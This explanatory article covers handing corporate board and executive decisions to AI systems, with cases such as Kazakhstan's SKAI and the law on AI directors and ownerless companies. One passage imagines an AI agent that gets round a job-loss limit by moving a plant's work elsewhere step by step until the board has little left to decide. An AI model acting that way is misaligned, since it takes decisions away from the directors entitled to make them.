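# Delegating Executive and Board-Level Decisions to AI Systems

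## What boards and executives decide, and what it means to hand a decision to an AI

Delegating executive and board-level decisions to AI means giving a computer system some or all of the authority that a company's directors and chief executive normally hold, such as authority to set a budget, buy a rival, dismiss a manager or close a factory. A company delegates a small decision when it lets software choose a supplier and sign the order. Asking a chatbot for advice about a merger is not delegation if the chief executive still makes the decision herself.

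In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, forecast "automated executives" and expected the main changes to be over by 1985, according to Romanova's (2025) dissertation on AI for boards of directors, *Development of management systems using artificial intelligence systems and machine learning methods*. He expected human managers to keep only the work that needed emotional contact with staff. He was wrong about the date, but boards are now considering how much to delegate to AI. Birchall (2026) reported in *Bots in the boardroom* that, in a survey of more than 400 directors, chief executives and finance chiefs, 49% of directors said their board was reviewing which decisions humans should keep. Board Intelligence, the firm behind the survey, sells AI software to boards, so its respondents may be more interested in the subject than most.

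### How authority runs in a company

Shareholders put up the money and elect the directors, but they do not run the business. *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023), a practice note on the law of Delaware, a leading US state for registering companies, describes investors as entrusting their capital to the directors. Open Casebook, a site for law students, treats the belief that shareholders run the company as a common mistake. The Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors* requires a company's business to be "managed by or under the direction of a board of directors". The words "under the direction of" let a board leave the actual managing to others.

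A board acts by majority vote. It can delegate most of its powers to a committee of its own members, but a committee cannot change the company's bylaws. The bylaws or the board determine how the company chooses its officers, meaning the chief executive and other senior managers. Under the Delaware Code, the holders of a majority of the shares can usually remove a director without giving a reason.

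Executives delegate in turn. GC100's *Guidance on Directors' Duties* (2018), which draws on the experience of senior lawyers and company secretaries at large British companies, says that managers and employees in larger companies take far more decisions than directors do, within strategies and policies that the board has set. The Chartered Governance Institute's *Directors general duties under the Companies Act 2006* (2022) suggests a written schedule of matters that only the board may decide, to keep the boundary clear. The OECD's *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Principles of Corporate Governance* (2023) indicates what it might include: strategy, annual budgets, how much risk to accept, large investments, acquisitions and sales of businesses, and the choice and replacement of the chief executive.

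Authority therefore passes from shareholders to directors to executives to staff, and each group can take back the authority it gave. An AI can be given authority at any level below the shareholders.

### Two old problems with acting for others

Such chains create what economists call the principal-agent problem. In *Theory of the Firm*, Jensen and Meckling (1976) defined an agency relationship as a contract in which one party, the principal, engages another, the agent, to perform a service that involves some power to decide. They argued that if both parties look after their own interests, the agent will not always do what is best for the principal.

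Selling a house is a familiar case. Suppose the estate agent earns a 2% commission. Holding out for another £10,000 brings the agent £200 and several more weekends of viewings, while the owner gives up £9,800 if the agent settles early. The owner also knows less than the agent about what buyers would pay. She might buy a second valuation, which is a monitoring cost. The agent might promise to waive the fee if the price falls below a floor, which is a bonding cost. The house may still sell for less than it would have if the agent had cared only about the owner, and Jensen and Meckling call that shortfall the residual loss. Their formula adds the three up:

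agency costs = monitoring costs + bonding costs + residual loss

The sum is almost never zero. Shareholders and managers have this relationship, and boards are in an awkward position between them, acting for the shareholders while supervising the executives. Directors also have a limited view of what they supervise, because they get most of their figures from the management team they oversee. *The rise of AI board members* (Bana and Julka, 2026) makes this weakness central to its case for AI in boardrooms.

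The main legal safeguard is fiduciary duty, the duty of someone who manages another's affairs to act loyally and carefully on their behalf. A director who persuades the company to rent a warehouse she owns at twice the market rate violates the duty of loyalty, because she has put her own interest first. Colleagues who approved the lease without asking what other warehouses cost may have breached the duty of care, which requires informed decisions. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* adds that directors should read what management gives them critically. This advice applies at least as well to a forecast from an AI system, though it was written with human managers in mind.

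### Why closing a plant is not a task

A manufacturer might have to decide whether to close a plant that loses £4 million a year and employs 300 people. GC100 gives closing a factory as an example of a big decision, one that needs more time and analysis than everyday business.

The closure is harder to judge than the scheduling of the plant's lorries, where everyone knows by Friday whether the goods went out on time. The directors have no agreed measure of success for the closure. One looks at next year's profit, another at whether the company will need the capacity when demand recovers. The Chartered Governance Institute tells directors that there is generally no absolute right or wrong approach, and GC100 accepts that two boards facing the same decision can reasonably decide differently. Results take years to arrive, and even then, if the company has closed the plant and survived, the directors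 won't know whether it would have done better by keeping it.

Several groups also have a claim on the outcome. Section 172 of the UK Companies Act 2006, *Duty to promote the success of the company*, requires directors to have regard to long-term consequences, employees, suppliers, customers, the community and the environment, among other things. When these considerations conflict, directors must choose what they believe, in good faith, will best promote the company's success for its members (its shareholders), rather than seek a compromise, and some groups may lose by it. In this case 300 people may lose their jobs through a vote in which they have no part, and that power over other people's work is a large part of why the decision belongs to the board.

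*Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026), a legal paper, argues that owners hand control to managers because managers can adapt when something unexpected happens. When the parameters of a decision are computable, that flexibility is worth less, and so is the human manager. This gives a useful test of how far machines might take over. Parts of the plant decision pass easily, such as redundancy costs or the price of shipping from another site. How much the company should give up to keep faith with a town does not look computable in the same way, at least until somebody has decided what the town's goodwill is worth. The argument therefore supports delegating the calculations much more strongly than the decision itself.

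### What an AI agent is

An AI agent is a language model that takes actions through tools over many steps, rather than only producing text. Economists use "agent" to mean a person who acts for someone else, and the two meanings overlap here. *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by the Singapore government's IMDA, describes an AI agent's usual parts. The model reasons and plans, written instructions give it a role and rules, memory holds what it needs from earlier work, and tools connect it to other systems, such as email, databases or payments.

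An agent in charge of buying for the plant might be told to keep the production line supplied at the lowest cost, within a monthly budget. It reads the stock database, finds that steel will run out in nine days, and checks its memory for which supplier delivered late last time. It emails two others for quotes, compares the replies, places an order through the payment tool and records what it did, then starts again. With more tools and a larger budget, the same loop could cover hiring, pricing and investment. Companies can also have a supervising agent hand work to specialised ones, much as a chief executive does with departments.

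IMDA distinguishes the range of actions an agent can take from its freedom to decide how to pursue a goal. An agent that can pay any invoice but must follow a checklist has a wide range of actions and little discretion. One that can only read the accounts has a narrow range, but it has wide discretion if it chooses what to investigate. A board that asks only how autonomous an agent is will not learn what actions it can take.

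### Five degrees of delegation

Consultants and researchers have already built several ladders for this. Accenture's, as Romanova describes it, has three rungs: assistant, adviser and actor. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) has five, named after the role left to the human user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. That scheme works well for one person with one task. It fits a board less well, because a board is a group that votes, and no rung describes a system whose vote counts as one among nine. For companies it helps to sort the cases by the place the AI holds:

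1. The AI advises when somebody asks it.
2. The AI observes meetings, with access to the papers and perhaps leave to speak, but no vote.
3. The AI decides within limits that people set.
4. The AI votes as a member of the board.
5. The AI runs the company, with no human decision-maker.

Strictly speaking, delegation starts only when the AI makes decisions within limits. When the AI only advises or observes, the board or executive keeps the power to decide, at least formally.

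In the plant example, the finance director asks an AI adviser to compare closing the plant, selling it and investing in it. The directors read the answer, argue and vote, so the decision is still theirs. Bana and Julka recount a trial at the Austrian company Giesswein in which researchers brought AI into executive meetings. The researchers found that AI helped most by disrupting settled patterns of thinking, provided the humans stayed engaged.

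Even an AI that only gives advice can shift power within a company. *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (Ferreira and Li, 2026) presents an economic model in which a chief executive has a private AI adviser. The chief executive then needs the directors' advice less, and so tells them less. In the model, companies respond by choosing less independent boards so that the chief executive will share more information. Those boards monitor less closely and dismiss fewer chief executives. Giving the board its own AI only partly fixes the problem. The model is theoretical and is not backed by data from real companies, but it is a good reason not to assume that limiting AI to advice makes it harmless.

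An AI observer follows every meeting and might point out, unprompted, that the plant manager's March forecast contradicts the one from September. The directors still decide, but they no longer choose when to hear from the AI. Pippa Begg, who runs Board Intelligence, told Birchall that AI could eventually interrupt a meeting to disagree, but she thought giving it a formal vote would be "a dangerous leap".

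Suppose the board lets an AI decide within limits, so that it can close any site that has lost money for six quarters if fewer than 50 jobs are lost. It could close a depot with 30 staff without any director reviewing the decision, but the board would have to decide whether to close the plant, which has 300. However, an AI that controls orders and hiring could bypass such limits by gradually moving the plant's work elsewhere and leaving vacancies unfilled. Each step would be within its authority, but together they could leave the board with little to vote on.

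When an AI and eight human directors vote on whether to close a plant, the AI's vote decides the outcome if the humans split four to four but changes nothing if they split six to two. Formally, the board decides in both cases, but the real power of the AI's seat depends on how divided the humans are. A board can also give an AI much the same power without giving it a seat. An executive whom Birchall interviewed said that some boards have used AI to break a stalemate, a job that normally falls to the chair.

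When the AI runs the company, it reads the accounts, closes the plant and sends out the redundancy notices. People chose to set up the system and what it should pursue, but no person decides whether to close this plant. The law professor Meir Dan-Cohen imagined a "personless corporation" of this kind, and John Armour and Horst Eidenmüller of Oxford later wrote of a "self-driving" one. Their ECGI summary, *Self-Driving Corporations?*, predicts that as companies use more AI, company law will become less a private convenience and more a kind of public regulation. Romanova also reports the legal scholar Martin Petrin's idea of a "fused" management, in which one system does the work of both the board and the executives. Because a board exists partly to check the people who manage, such a system would have to check itself.

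Under all of these arrangements, human directors at least decide whether to deploy AI, because that decision is clearly part of the board's responsibility for strategy, as *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out.

### Why companies might do it, and why they hesitate

Supporters argue that an AI can quickly work through years of data before a meeting, while directors are part-time and often overstretched. The INSEAD working paper *AI and Corporate Governance* argues that an AI can also keep monitoring the company between meetings. An executive who opened a plant may fight to keep it open for the sake of his reputation. An AI has no career to protect, though it can still carry biases from its training or instructions. An often-quoted poll of 500 chief executives, cited in *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?*, found that 94% thought AI could give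 better counsel than at least one of their directors. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because "at least one" is a low bar and the chief executives were rating people who can dismiss them.

The first objection is that a bot cannot be held personally responsible in law, as Joanne McEnteggart of the fund-services firm IQ-EQ told Birchall, and it has no savings or reputation to lose. The second is that someone has to tell it what counts as success, which is what directors disagree about when they argue over a plant. The third is that a board may come to depend on a tool that few of its members understand. Mark Freebairn, who heads the board practice at the search firm Odgers, asked how anyone can test whether what an algorithm tells them is right. This is harder for a board decision than for a lorry schedule, which can be checked within days.

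## AI systems that have been given a place in the boardroom

Companies have announced AI directors since 2014, but most AI systems that boards use today only advise. A few attend meetings as observers. The best-documented AI with a vote is SKAI, which joined the board of Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment company), in 2025. An AI system's title is not a reliable sign of its power. The first program that the press called a director had no legal vote, and Kazakhstan's financial regulator disputes SKAI's appointment.

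### Tools that advise

In April 2026, Lloyds Banking Group became the first company in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed companies, to acknowledge using an AI agent to support its boardroom, Birchall reported, citing *The Times*. Directors and executives reportedly use it to plan agendas, analyse material before high-level meetings and counter human bias. It has no vote, and its influence comes before the meeting starts. The agenda affects when and for how long directors discuss a subject, and they rarely vote on something that isn't on it. The agent's influence at Lloyds therefore depends on how often people change the agendas it suggests.

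Diligent sells software that directors use to share documents and run meetings, and it now also offers a board bot. Its chief executive, Brian Stafford, described some of its customers' experiments to Birchall. One chief executive has AI play an activist investor, the kind who buys shares to press for changes. Others build digital replicas of their colleagues to rehearse difficult discussions. At a company that makes many acquisitions, a director asks the AI to argue against every deal.

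Suppose that company is about to pay £80 million for a rival, and the AI points out that a fifth of the rival's sales come from one customer whose contract ends next year. Stafford argues that such a tool spares the board an awkward argument because nobody at the table has to play devil's advocate. But the objection has no effect unless a director takes it up, whereas a human director who opposed the deal could vote against it, have the dissent put in the minutes or resign. And because this AI opposes everything, the directors can't tell from its opposition whether the deal is bad. They still have to judge how good the objection is.

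Stafford also told Birchall about a chief executive who said he would replace a couple of his directors with AI at once, and asked whether it could cost half what he pays them. He wanted "to make them nervous". He was half joking, but directors are supposed to supervise the chief executive, and an adviser he can use to frighten them does little to help them do that. All these stories come from Stafford, who sells the product. Joanne McEnteggart, whose firm IQ-EQ administers around 30,000 board meetings a year in 25 countries, described more routine uses to Birchall. She said that for now AI mostly summarises board papers and tidies up minutes, although one director she had known for years had begun asking questions that never came up before.

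In the trial at Giesswein, an Austrian maker of wool shoes and clothing, the AI's role was closer to membership because the whole management team heard its contributions at meetings and could argue with them. The AI had no authority, and the executives were free to ignore it.

Bana and Julka report that AI disrupted the team's settled thinking. This is useful evidence about how AI affects discussion, but much weaker evidence about its effect on decisions. A trial in one firm cannot show what a similar team would have decided without AI, or whether those decisions would have made more money. The executives also knew that something unusual was happening in their meetings, and a good outside consultant might have shaken up their habits just as well. A stronger test would randomly assign AI to some of a company's decisions, or to some companies in a large group, and follow the results for several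 years.

### Observers at IHC and Deep Knowledge Ventures

In February 2024, International Holding Company (IHC), a large Abu Dhabi conglomerate, appointed an AI system called Aiden Insight to its board as a non-voting observer. G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, developed Aiden with Microsoft. IHC planned to use Aiden to analyse company data continuously, assess risks, follow market trends and provide findings during board meetings.

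An observer of this kind can inform directors but cannot vote. It might point out that a subsidiary's debts have grown for five quarters while its managers kept forecasting a recovery, and the directors could act on that or ignore it. IHC's announcement described what Aiden was supposed to do and is not evidence of what it has done. Aiden's independence is also open to question, since Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed chaired both IHC and G42 when IHC made the appointment. A human observer from a company with the same chair would face questions about whose interests they put first.

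In 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong venture capital firm that invested in biotechnology, announced that it had appointed a program called VITAL to its board. VITAL never had a legal vote, although news reports in May of that year credited it with an equal vote on investments and many later accounts repeat this. Hong Kong company law did not recognise software as a director, and Dmitry Kaminskiy, a partner in the firm, later described VITAL as a member with observer status.

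VITAL predates today's language models and could not have followed a board discussion. It assessed the prospects of young biotechnology companies using data such as their finances, clinical trials, patents and earlier funding. Its assessments may nevertheless have counted for more than a vote. According to Kaminskiy, the board agreed not to make an investment unless VITAL's analysis supported it. Under that agreement, a negative assessment would have stopped a deal that every partner wanted, which a single vote against could not have done.

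The agreement gave VITAL a veto in practice, although VITAL could only block purchases and the partners could drop the agreement whenever they liked. Kaminskiy credited VITAL with keeping the firm out of overhyped projects that might have ruined it. This is hard to check because nobody knows which of those projects the partners would have bought without VITAL.

### How SKAI came to sit on Samruk-Kazyna's board

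Samruk-Kazyna controls many of Kazakhstan's biggest companies, including its national oil and gas, uranium, railway and electricity grid companies. *Kazakhstan Rethinks the Future of Its $96 Billion State Fund* (Smolina, 2026) reports that the president recently put its assets at $96 billion. The government is the only shareholder and the prime minister chairs the board.

SKAI (Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence) joined the board of Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, on 26 September 2025, according to *Board of Directors and its Committees*, part of the fund's 2025 annual report. The fund showed it to President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev at a technology forum on 2 October. The fund's launch statement, *First in the Region* (2025), described SKAI as a digital independent board member with voting rights. Marabai (2025), in *Your country's sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?*,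 reported that it could vote on matters including strategy and finance. Fergana News, a regional news site, asked whether the appointment would help the fund or was just a publicity stunt.

SKAI is built on Alem LLM, a Kazakh language model, and runs in a closed network on a supercomputer belonging to Kazakhtelecom, a telecommunications company in the fund's portfolio. The fund gave it the board's decisions since 2008, internal and external regulations, and other documents from its archive. The fund said SKAI had undergone "appropriate training" but did not explain what this involved. Engineers might have adjusted the model itself using past decisions, or only let it search the documents when answering questions. A model adjusted on past decisions would tend to reproduce the board's habits, while one that searches the archive could just as easily point out where the board went wrong.

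Samruk-Kazyna sees a benefit in this history, and its *Artificial Intelligence as a Strategic Tool* credits SKAI with ensuring continuity in management decisions. Continuity is worth less if the earlier decisions were poor, and *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna* (Kemelova, 2026) reports that in December 2026 Tokayev criticised the fund for ineffective boards of directors.

### The first meeting

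Samruk-Kazyna's *Olzhas Bektenov to Hold a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025) describes SKAI's first meeting, in October 2025, at which the board reviewed the fund's results for the first nine months of the year. The prime minister, Olzhas Bektenov, raised the fund's duty to support domestic manufacturers. SKAI reported that purchases from them had reached 721 billion tenge, up 75% from 411 billion in the same months of 2024. It also forecast that purchases would be well above the year's plan, partly because of a locomotive deal.

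According to SKAI's figures, the fund had signed 7,227 contracts with 497 domestic producers, against 414 contracts with 516 producers a year earlier. Unless some producers shared a contract, 414 contracts cannot cover 516 producers. If 414 is right, the average contract shrank from about 1 billion tenge to about 100 million in a year, and a careful director would want to know why. The government published the same figures in *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025). Any mistake may have come from SKAI, from the data it received or from whoever wrote the press release. Neither account mentions a director asking about the figures.

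After the meeting, the fund's managers were told to finish infrastructure projects on time and buy more from domestic producers. These instructions can't be attributed to SKAI, because the prime minister had raised domestic purchasing himself. SKAI seems to have acted more like a finance officer reporting results than a director opposing a plan. According to Birchall, Nurlan Zhakupov, the fund's chief executive at the time, said that SKAI "voted on all the items". He did not say how it voted, and neither account of the meeting gives a vote count.

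### What the vote could decide

By the end of 2025, SKAI had taken part in six of the seven meetings held since its election. The annual report gives only "objective reasons" for directors' absences, so it is unclear why SKAI missed one. The board dealt with 79 matters at 21 meetings that year, and at that average rate SKAI would have voted on about 23. The board's business in 2025 included budgets, bond issues and the buying and selling of stakes in companies, but SKAI joined too late for much of it.

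The directors voted in absentia in 16 of the 21 meetings, which leaves an AI little chance to persuade anyone. Much of the detailed work also happens in committees, and SKAI belongs to neither the audit committee nor the committee on nominations and pay. The audit committee alone met 20 times in 2025 and reviewed 51 matters, including the fund's accounts and its anti-corruption policy. Its members come to a board vote having already discussed the evidence at length.

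The board decides by simple majority. When SKAI joined, there were six human directors, because an aide to the president had left the board the day before. SKAI's vote would have decided the outcome if the six had split three to three. A seventh human director, Yerbolat Dossayev, joined on 20 December but missed all three meetings held in the rest of the month, so during 2025 SKAI never voted alongside more than six people.

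The board now has eight members, seven of them human, so SKAI can no longer break a tie among the humans. It can still create a tie by voting with three directors against the other four, and the fund's rule for ties would then decide the result. Close votes are probably rare because the prime minister chairs the board and the government can dismiss its members.

No published record shows SKAI changing a decision. The annual report gives the number of decisions but not the individual votes, and it mentions no proposal that the board altered or rejected because of SKAI. It says the fund's digital and AI tools allowed "more informed decision-making", but gives no example. Minutes that showed SKAI opposing a purchase, followed by a lower price or a cancelled deal, would be evidence of its influence. Even a list of the votes it lost would help by showing that SKAI sometimes disagrees with the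 rest of the board.

### How independent SKAI is

Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors*, a chapter of its sustainability report, lists four independent directors among the eight members. All four are human, so the count excludes the AI system that the fund introduced as an independent member.

There are good reasons to leave SKAI out. Independent directors are supposed to judge management without depending on it, but SKAI gets its documents from the fund and its computing power from Kazakhtelecom, which the fund controls. The fund's rules require directors to declare conflicts of interest and abstain when they have one. A human director who relied on Kazakhtelecom for an office and staff would have to consider this rule before voting on the company's budget, but nobody has explained how it applies to SKAI.

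Better data could make SKAI more useful as a check on management. The Russian edition of Samruk-Kazyna's annual report, *Годовой Отчет за 2025 год*, describes a pilot called SKAI Data, which collects production figures from some of the fund's companies in close to real time. Suppose a mining company reports in March that output is on target, while the daily figures show it falling since January. A board member with direct access to those figures could raise the discrepancy before the quarterly report arrived. Directors learn about managers mostly from the managers themselves, and this access would reduce that dependence. They would still depend on someone in each company to enter the figures correctly.

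The fund is also combining its more than 35 AI agents, in areas such as finance, procurement and legal work, into a "SKAI Assistant", and it wants AI to support up to 70% of decisions within two years. If the same family of systems helps managers write a proposal and then votes on it, the vote is a weak check, because an error in the shared data or the underlying model could go unnoticed at both stages.

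### Whether the appointment is lawful

Kazakhstan's financial regulator thinks the appointment breaches national law, according to Birchall. The main statute, the Law on Joint Stock Companies (Republic of Kazakhstan, *Об акционерных обществах*, 2003), governs how these companies form their boards, elect their officers and hold them responsible.

The likely objection is that a director must be a human being. Kazakhstan Temir Zholy (KTZ), the state railway, belongs to the fund and is subject to the same Law. Only individuals may serve on KTZ's board, and they may not delegate their duties to anyone else, according to *Summary of the Constitution of the Company*, an appendix to the draft listing document KTZ filed in Hong Kong in 2026. If KTZ took this rule from the Law, it would bind the fund as well, and SKAI could not be a director. The fund also has a special law of its own, so a defence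 of the appointment would probably have to start there. Many other countries also require directors to be natural persons.

The same listing document has a section called *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder*, which describes SKAI as "an additional member on a pilot basis" of the fund's board, appointed by the government to improve transparency and the quality of decisions. The section lists only seven members because it leaves out Nurlan Baibazarov, a presidential aide who joined in April 2026. In May the Kazakhstan Stock Exchange (KASE) announced a board of "eight people" in *Composition of SWF Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors changed* (2026). That count is correct only if it includes SKAI.

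*Kazakhstan appoints AI board member to sovereign wealth fund, awards voting rights* (Khodjayev, 2025) reported before the first meeting that SKAI would take part under a testing regime, so the word "pilot" need not mean that the fund was retreating from its earlier claims. The filing does not explain whether a pilot member's vote counts towards the majority like any other, or whether the board records it for comparison and decides without it.

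The fund could protect itself by ensuring that every resolution has a majority among the human directors alone, so that the result would stand even if a court struck out SKAI's vote. But SKAI's vote would then be only advisory in effect. The legal risk is greatest when SKAI's vote would decide the outcome, such as in a three-to-three split over the sale of a company, because the losing side or a disappointed buyer would have an obvious reason to challenge the sale.

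SKAI's future on the board is now uncertain for other reasons. Samruk-Kazyna still listed it as a member in late August 2026. On 11 November the authorities detained Zhakupov, who had called SKAI's appointment "a quantum leap", on suspicion of a corruption-related offence. On 1 December the government appointed a new chief executive, and Tokayev called for proposals to reform the fund within a month.

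No evidence links SKAI to the suspected offence or shows that it had information that could have exposed one. But the fund had promised that SKAI would make the fund's governance more transparent, and procurement is a fair place to check whether it did. According to Kemelova, Tokayev complained that the fund writes its own purchasing rules, makes the purchases and checks its own compliance. He also noted that 57% of its purchases without competition were deals between its own companies. At its first meeting, SKAI reported on how much the fund bought from domestic producers. One test of its value as a director would be whether it ever questioned how the fund chose those producers.

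### How common AI is in boardrooms

Mark Freebairn of the search firm Odgers told Birchall that he knew of boards that had given a bot a seat and a vote, but called the practice "very uncommon". He did not name the boards, so it is unclear whether those votes have legal force.

Advice from AI is far more widespread, but its extent is harder to measure. The 49% in the survey by Board Intelligence, which sells such software, is the share of directors whose boards are reviewing which decisions to keep for humans. It does not measure how many boards use AI, since a board could hold such a review before buying any AI, or rely on AI every month without ever having discussed the matter.

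Birchall found that boards often use these tools without a formal policy, which makes any count of their use unreliable. For example, a director might paste a board pack into a chatbot before a meeting and ask the best questions it suggests. The other directors wouldn't know where the questions came from, and the company might have no record that a chatbot was used.

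## Whether the law lets an AI hold office or run a company

An AI cannot lawfully be a company director in Delaware, Britain or Germany. The law is much looser about who does the work that directors delegate. Some American scholars argue that software could control a company with no human owner. Lawmakers in Delaware and Argentina have drafted bills that would explicitly allow AI-run companies.

### Who may be a director

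Section 141(b) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law* requires each director to be "a natural person", meaning a human being, which rules out both companies and software. Section 141(a) puts the board in charge, but it lets a company's certificate of incorporation, its founding document, give the board's powers to another "person or persons", without the word "natural". Delaware's general definition of a person covers individuals and bodies such as companies and partnerships, but not programs, so this exception does not let the certificate name an AI directly. A founder could still name a second company and let an AI run it, so the exception may allow an AI to exercise the board's powers indirectly.

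The British rule is easier to satisfy. Section 155 of the Companies Act 2006 requires at least one director to be a natural person, and the others can be companies. A board with one human director and four corporate directors, each voting as its AI recommends, would satisfy section 155 even if the human lost every vote. If the four are British companies, though, each needs its own human director, who can ignore the AI. In 2015 Parliament passed a rule that would generally require every director to be a natural person, but a decade later the government had not brought it into force.

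German stock corporations have a management board, which runs the company on its own responsibility, and a supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the managers. Under sections 76 and 100 of the Stock Corporation Act, members of both boards must be natural persons with full legal capacity. This includes the chief executive, who sits on the management board. Supervisory board members also may not have others perform their duties.

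Bana and Julka see such rules as a way to keep accountability with human decision-makers. A court can order a human director to pay damages or ban her from running companies. Banning an AI system would achieve little, because its owner could bring the same model back under another name.

### Holding office and holding power

A Delaware board decision that depends on an AI's vote is invalid, because an AI cannot lawfully be a director. Suppose a board of five approves a purchase by three votes to two, and an AI cast one of the three. The four lawful directors split two to two, so the purchase has no valid approval. The Kazakh regulator's objection to SKAI raises the same problem.

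The law restricts executive posts less than board seats. Delaware's section on officers has no "natural person" requirement, but its wording implies that officers are persons, so a court might not accept an AI as an officer. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 also requires the chief executive and finance chief of a company listed in the United States to certify its accounts, with criminal penalties for knowingly false certificates. A listed company would need people to do this even if it called an AI its chief executive. A small private company would face fewer obstacles, but giving an AI the title would add little to what it could already do with access to the company's bank account.

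An AI can already exercise delegated power without holding office. Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which two programs can form a binding contract even if no person reviewed the terms. An AI agent can therefore order £300,000 of steel on a company's behalf, and the company owes the money. Legally, the AI is a tool the company uses to act, much like an automated trading system.

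Bana and Julka distinguish authority to decide from support for decisions, and write that most legal systems do not permit boards to transfer core management authority to AI. The distinction works for a merger but not for the steel order, where the AI decides and nobody thinks the law forbids it. A more useful test is whether the directors can still intervene. In *Grimes v. Donald* (1996), a shareholder challenged a contract that let a chief executive leave with a large payment if he thought the board was interfering unreasonably. Delaware's Supreme Court did not accept that the board had abdicated by agreeing to it, since many ordinary contracts limit what a board can do later. A contract that required a company to pay $20 million for overruling its AI would raise the same question more acutely, because the directors could still overrule the AI but might never be able to afford to.

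### A company with no members

The boldest argument for AI control avoids boards altogether. Many American businesses are limited liability companies (LLCs), which have no board unless the owners want one. The owners are called members, and a contract known as the operating agreement sets most of the rules. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014) and a later article that a founder could use this freedom to leave software in control:

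1. The founder sets up an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement that requires the company to do whatever a particular program decides.
3. The founder puts money and other assets into the company.
4. The founder resigns as a member, which leaves the company with none.

The program would still not be a legal person, but the company is one. The company can own property, make contracts and go to court, and it has to act as the program decides. Bayern argued that this would give the program most of the practical benefits of legal personhood without any legislature granting them.

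The argument depends on what happens after the founder leaves. Under the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act of 2006, a model law that many states have adopted, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. The model law lists the rules that an operating agreement cannot change, and the 90-day rule is not among them. Bayern concluded that the agreement could let the company continue indefinitely without a member. In case a court insisted on a member, he proposed that the founder create two LLCs, make each the sole member of the other, and then withdraw from both.

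John Nay, who founded the legal AI company Norm Ai, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's secretary of state, cite a similar claim from a 2023 essay that Nay co-wrote for *Science* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026). The essay argued that nothing in several states' laws clearly prevents an AI from operating a company without a human in charge. Without a clear prohibition, a court can still decide that a statute rules this out, even if the legislators never thought to ban it.

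Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who writes on AI, thought courts would do that. In *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018), he replied that LLC statutes do not permit a company to go on forever without members. The grace period is clearly meant to give a sole owner's heirs time to take over the business after a death, not to permit permanently ownerless companies. The operating agreement is also a problem, because it is an agreement of the members and there are none after the founder resigns.

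Scherer's argument is more convincing, at least on the company with no members. The pair of LLCs that own each other is harder to dismiss, because each does have a member. A judge could still treat the arrangement as a sham or order both companies to dissolve, but only if someone noticed it and brought a case.

Lynn LoPucki, a specialist in bankruptcy and company law, took Bayern's argument as a warning. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), he argued that companies controlled by software would do best in crime and other antisocial activities, where they have the greatest advantage over companies run by people. The threat of prison can deter a human fraudster but not a program. The company would also conceal the program, so a supplier or bank might not know that no person was in charge. LoPucki doubted that any one government could stop such companies, because companies can easily re-register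 elsewhere and states compete for their registration fees.

Much of this warning holds even if Scherer is right about the statutes. A criminal does not need a court to approve his LLC if his bank does not look closely at it. Governments often cannot tell who controls the companies they register, and in March 2025 the US Treasury exempted American companies from a recent duty to report their owners. But LoPucki's worst case does not require an ownerless company. A founder who stays on as the sole member and never checks the accounts gives the program almost as much freedom, and this is easier to arrange, though it leaves investigators a person to find.

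### What laws on blockchain organisations add

Several US states have passed laws for decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs. Members of a DAO pool money, usually vote with digital tokens, and rely on smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that carry out agreed rules automatically. Vermont passed a law on blockchain-based companies in 2018, and Wyoming, Tennessee and Utah later passed their own. Wyoming's 2021 act went furthest towards management by software. As first passed, it let a DAO's founding document put a smart contract in charge of managing the organisation, provided someone could update the code.

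This weakens the claim that American company law cannot allow software to manage a company. It gives much less support to Bayern's ownerless company, because a Wyoming DAO is an LLC and normally has members. A smart contract also has little of the discretion that an executive needs. If members vote to pay a developer $50,000, the contract makes the payment, whereas an AI manager might have to decide whether the developer's work was worth the money. Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, draws the same distinction between the blockchain laws and Delaware's proposal, because the proposal would specifically allow AI agents to be managers.

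### Proposals to open the boardroom

*Boards-R-Us* (2014), by Stephen Bainbridge and Todd Henderson, was one of the earliest proposals to relax the natural-person rule, though it had little to do with AI. It would let shareholders elect a firm, called a "board service provider," instead of a group of individuals. The firm would do all of the board's work, much as an accounting firm does an audit. It could employ full-time specialists and would have a reputation to protect. It would also have more money than most individual directors to pay damages if shareholders sued.

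Such a firm could use AI for as much of the work as it liked, and there would still be a company to sue. This makes the proposal a legally better way to use AI on a board than giving the software itself a seat. But it also creates a new risk. If one provider served 200 companies with the same model, a flaw in how the model assessed debt could lead all 200 boards to make the same mistake at the same time, which is less likely with ordinary boards.

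Zhaoyi Li built on this idea in *Artificial Fiduciaries* (2024). Joan MacLeod Heminway, a law professor at the University of Tennessee, explains in her review, *Bots as Corporate Directors?* (2026), that Li would let AI agents serve as independent directors, always in a minority, with a role somewhere between a human fiduciary and a tool. Li hopes they would reduce agency costs and make boards more independent. Legislatures would have to drop the natural-person requirement for these seats and set a minimum number of human directors. Li also suggests term limits, rules on renewing the AI's contract and voting rights, and a right for shareholders to sue an artificial fiduciary.

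That right to sue would be worth little unless somebody provided money to back it. Li's account of the duty of care is more useful. Courts usually judge a human director's care by what she read and asked before voting. For an AI director, Li would look at the quality and sources of its training data and at how the board selected and evaluated it. Her account of loyalty similarly depends on impartial programmers and on the people who hire them, so in practice both duties would fall largely on people who are not directors.

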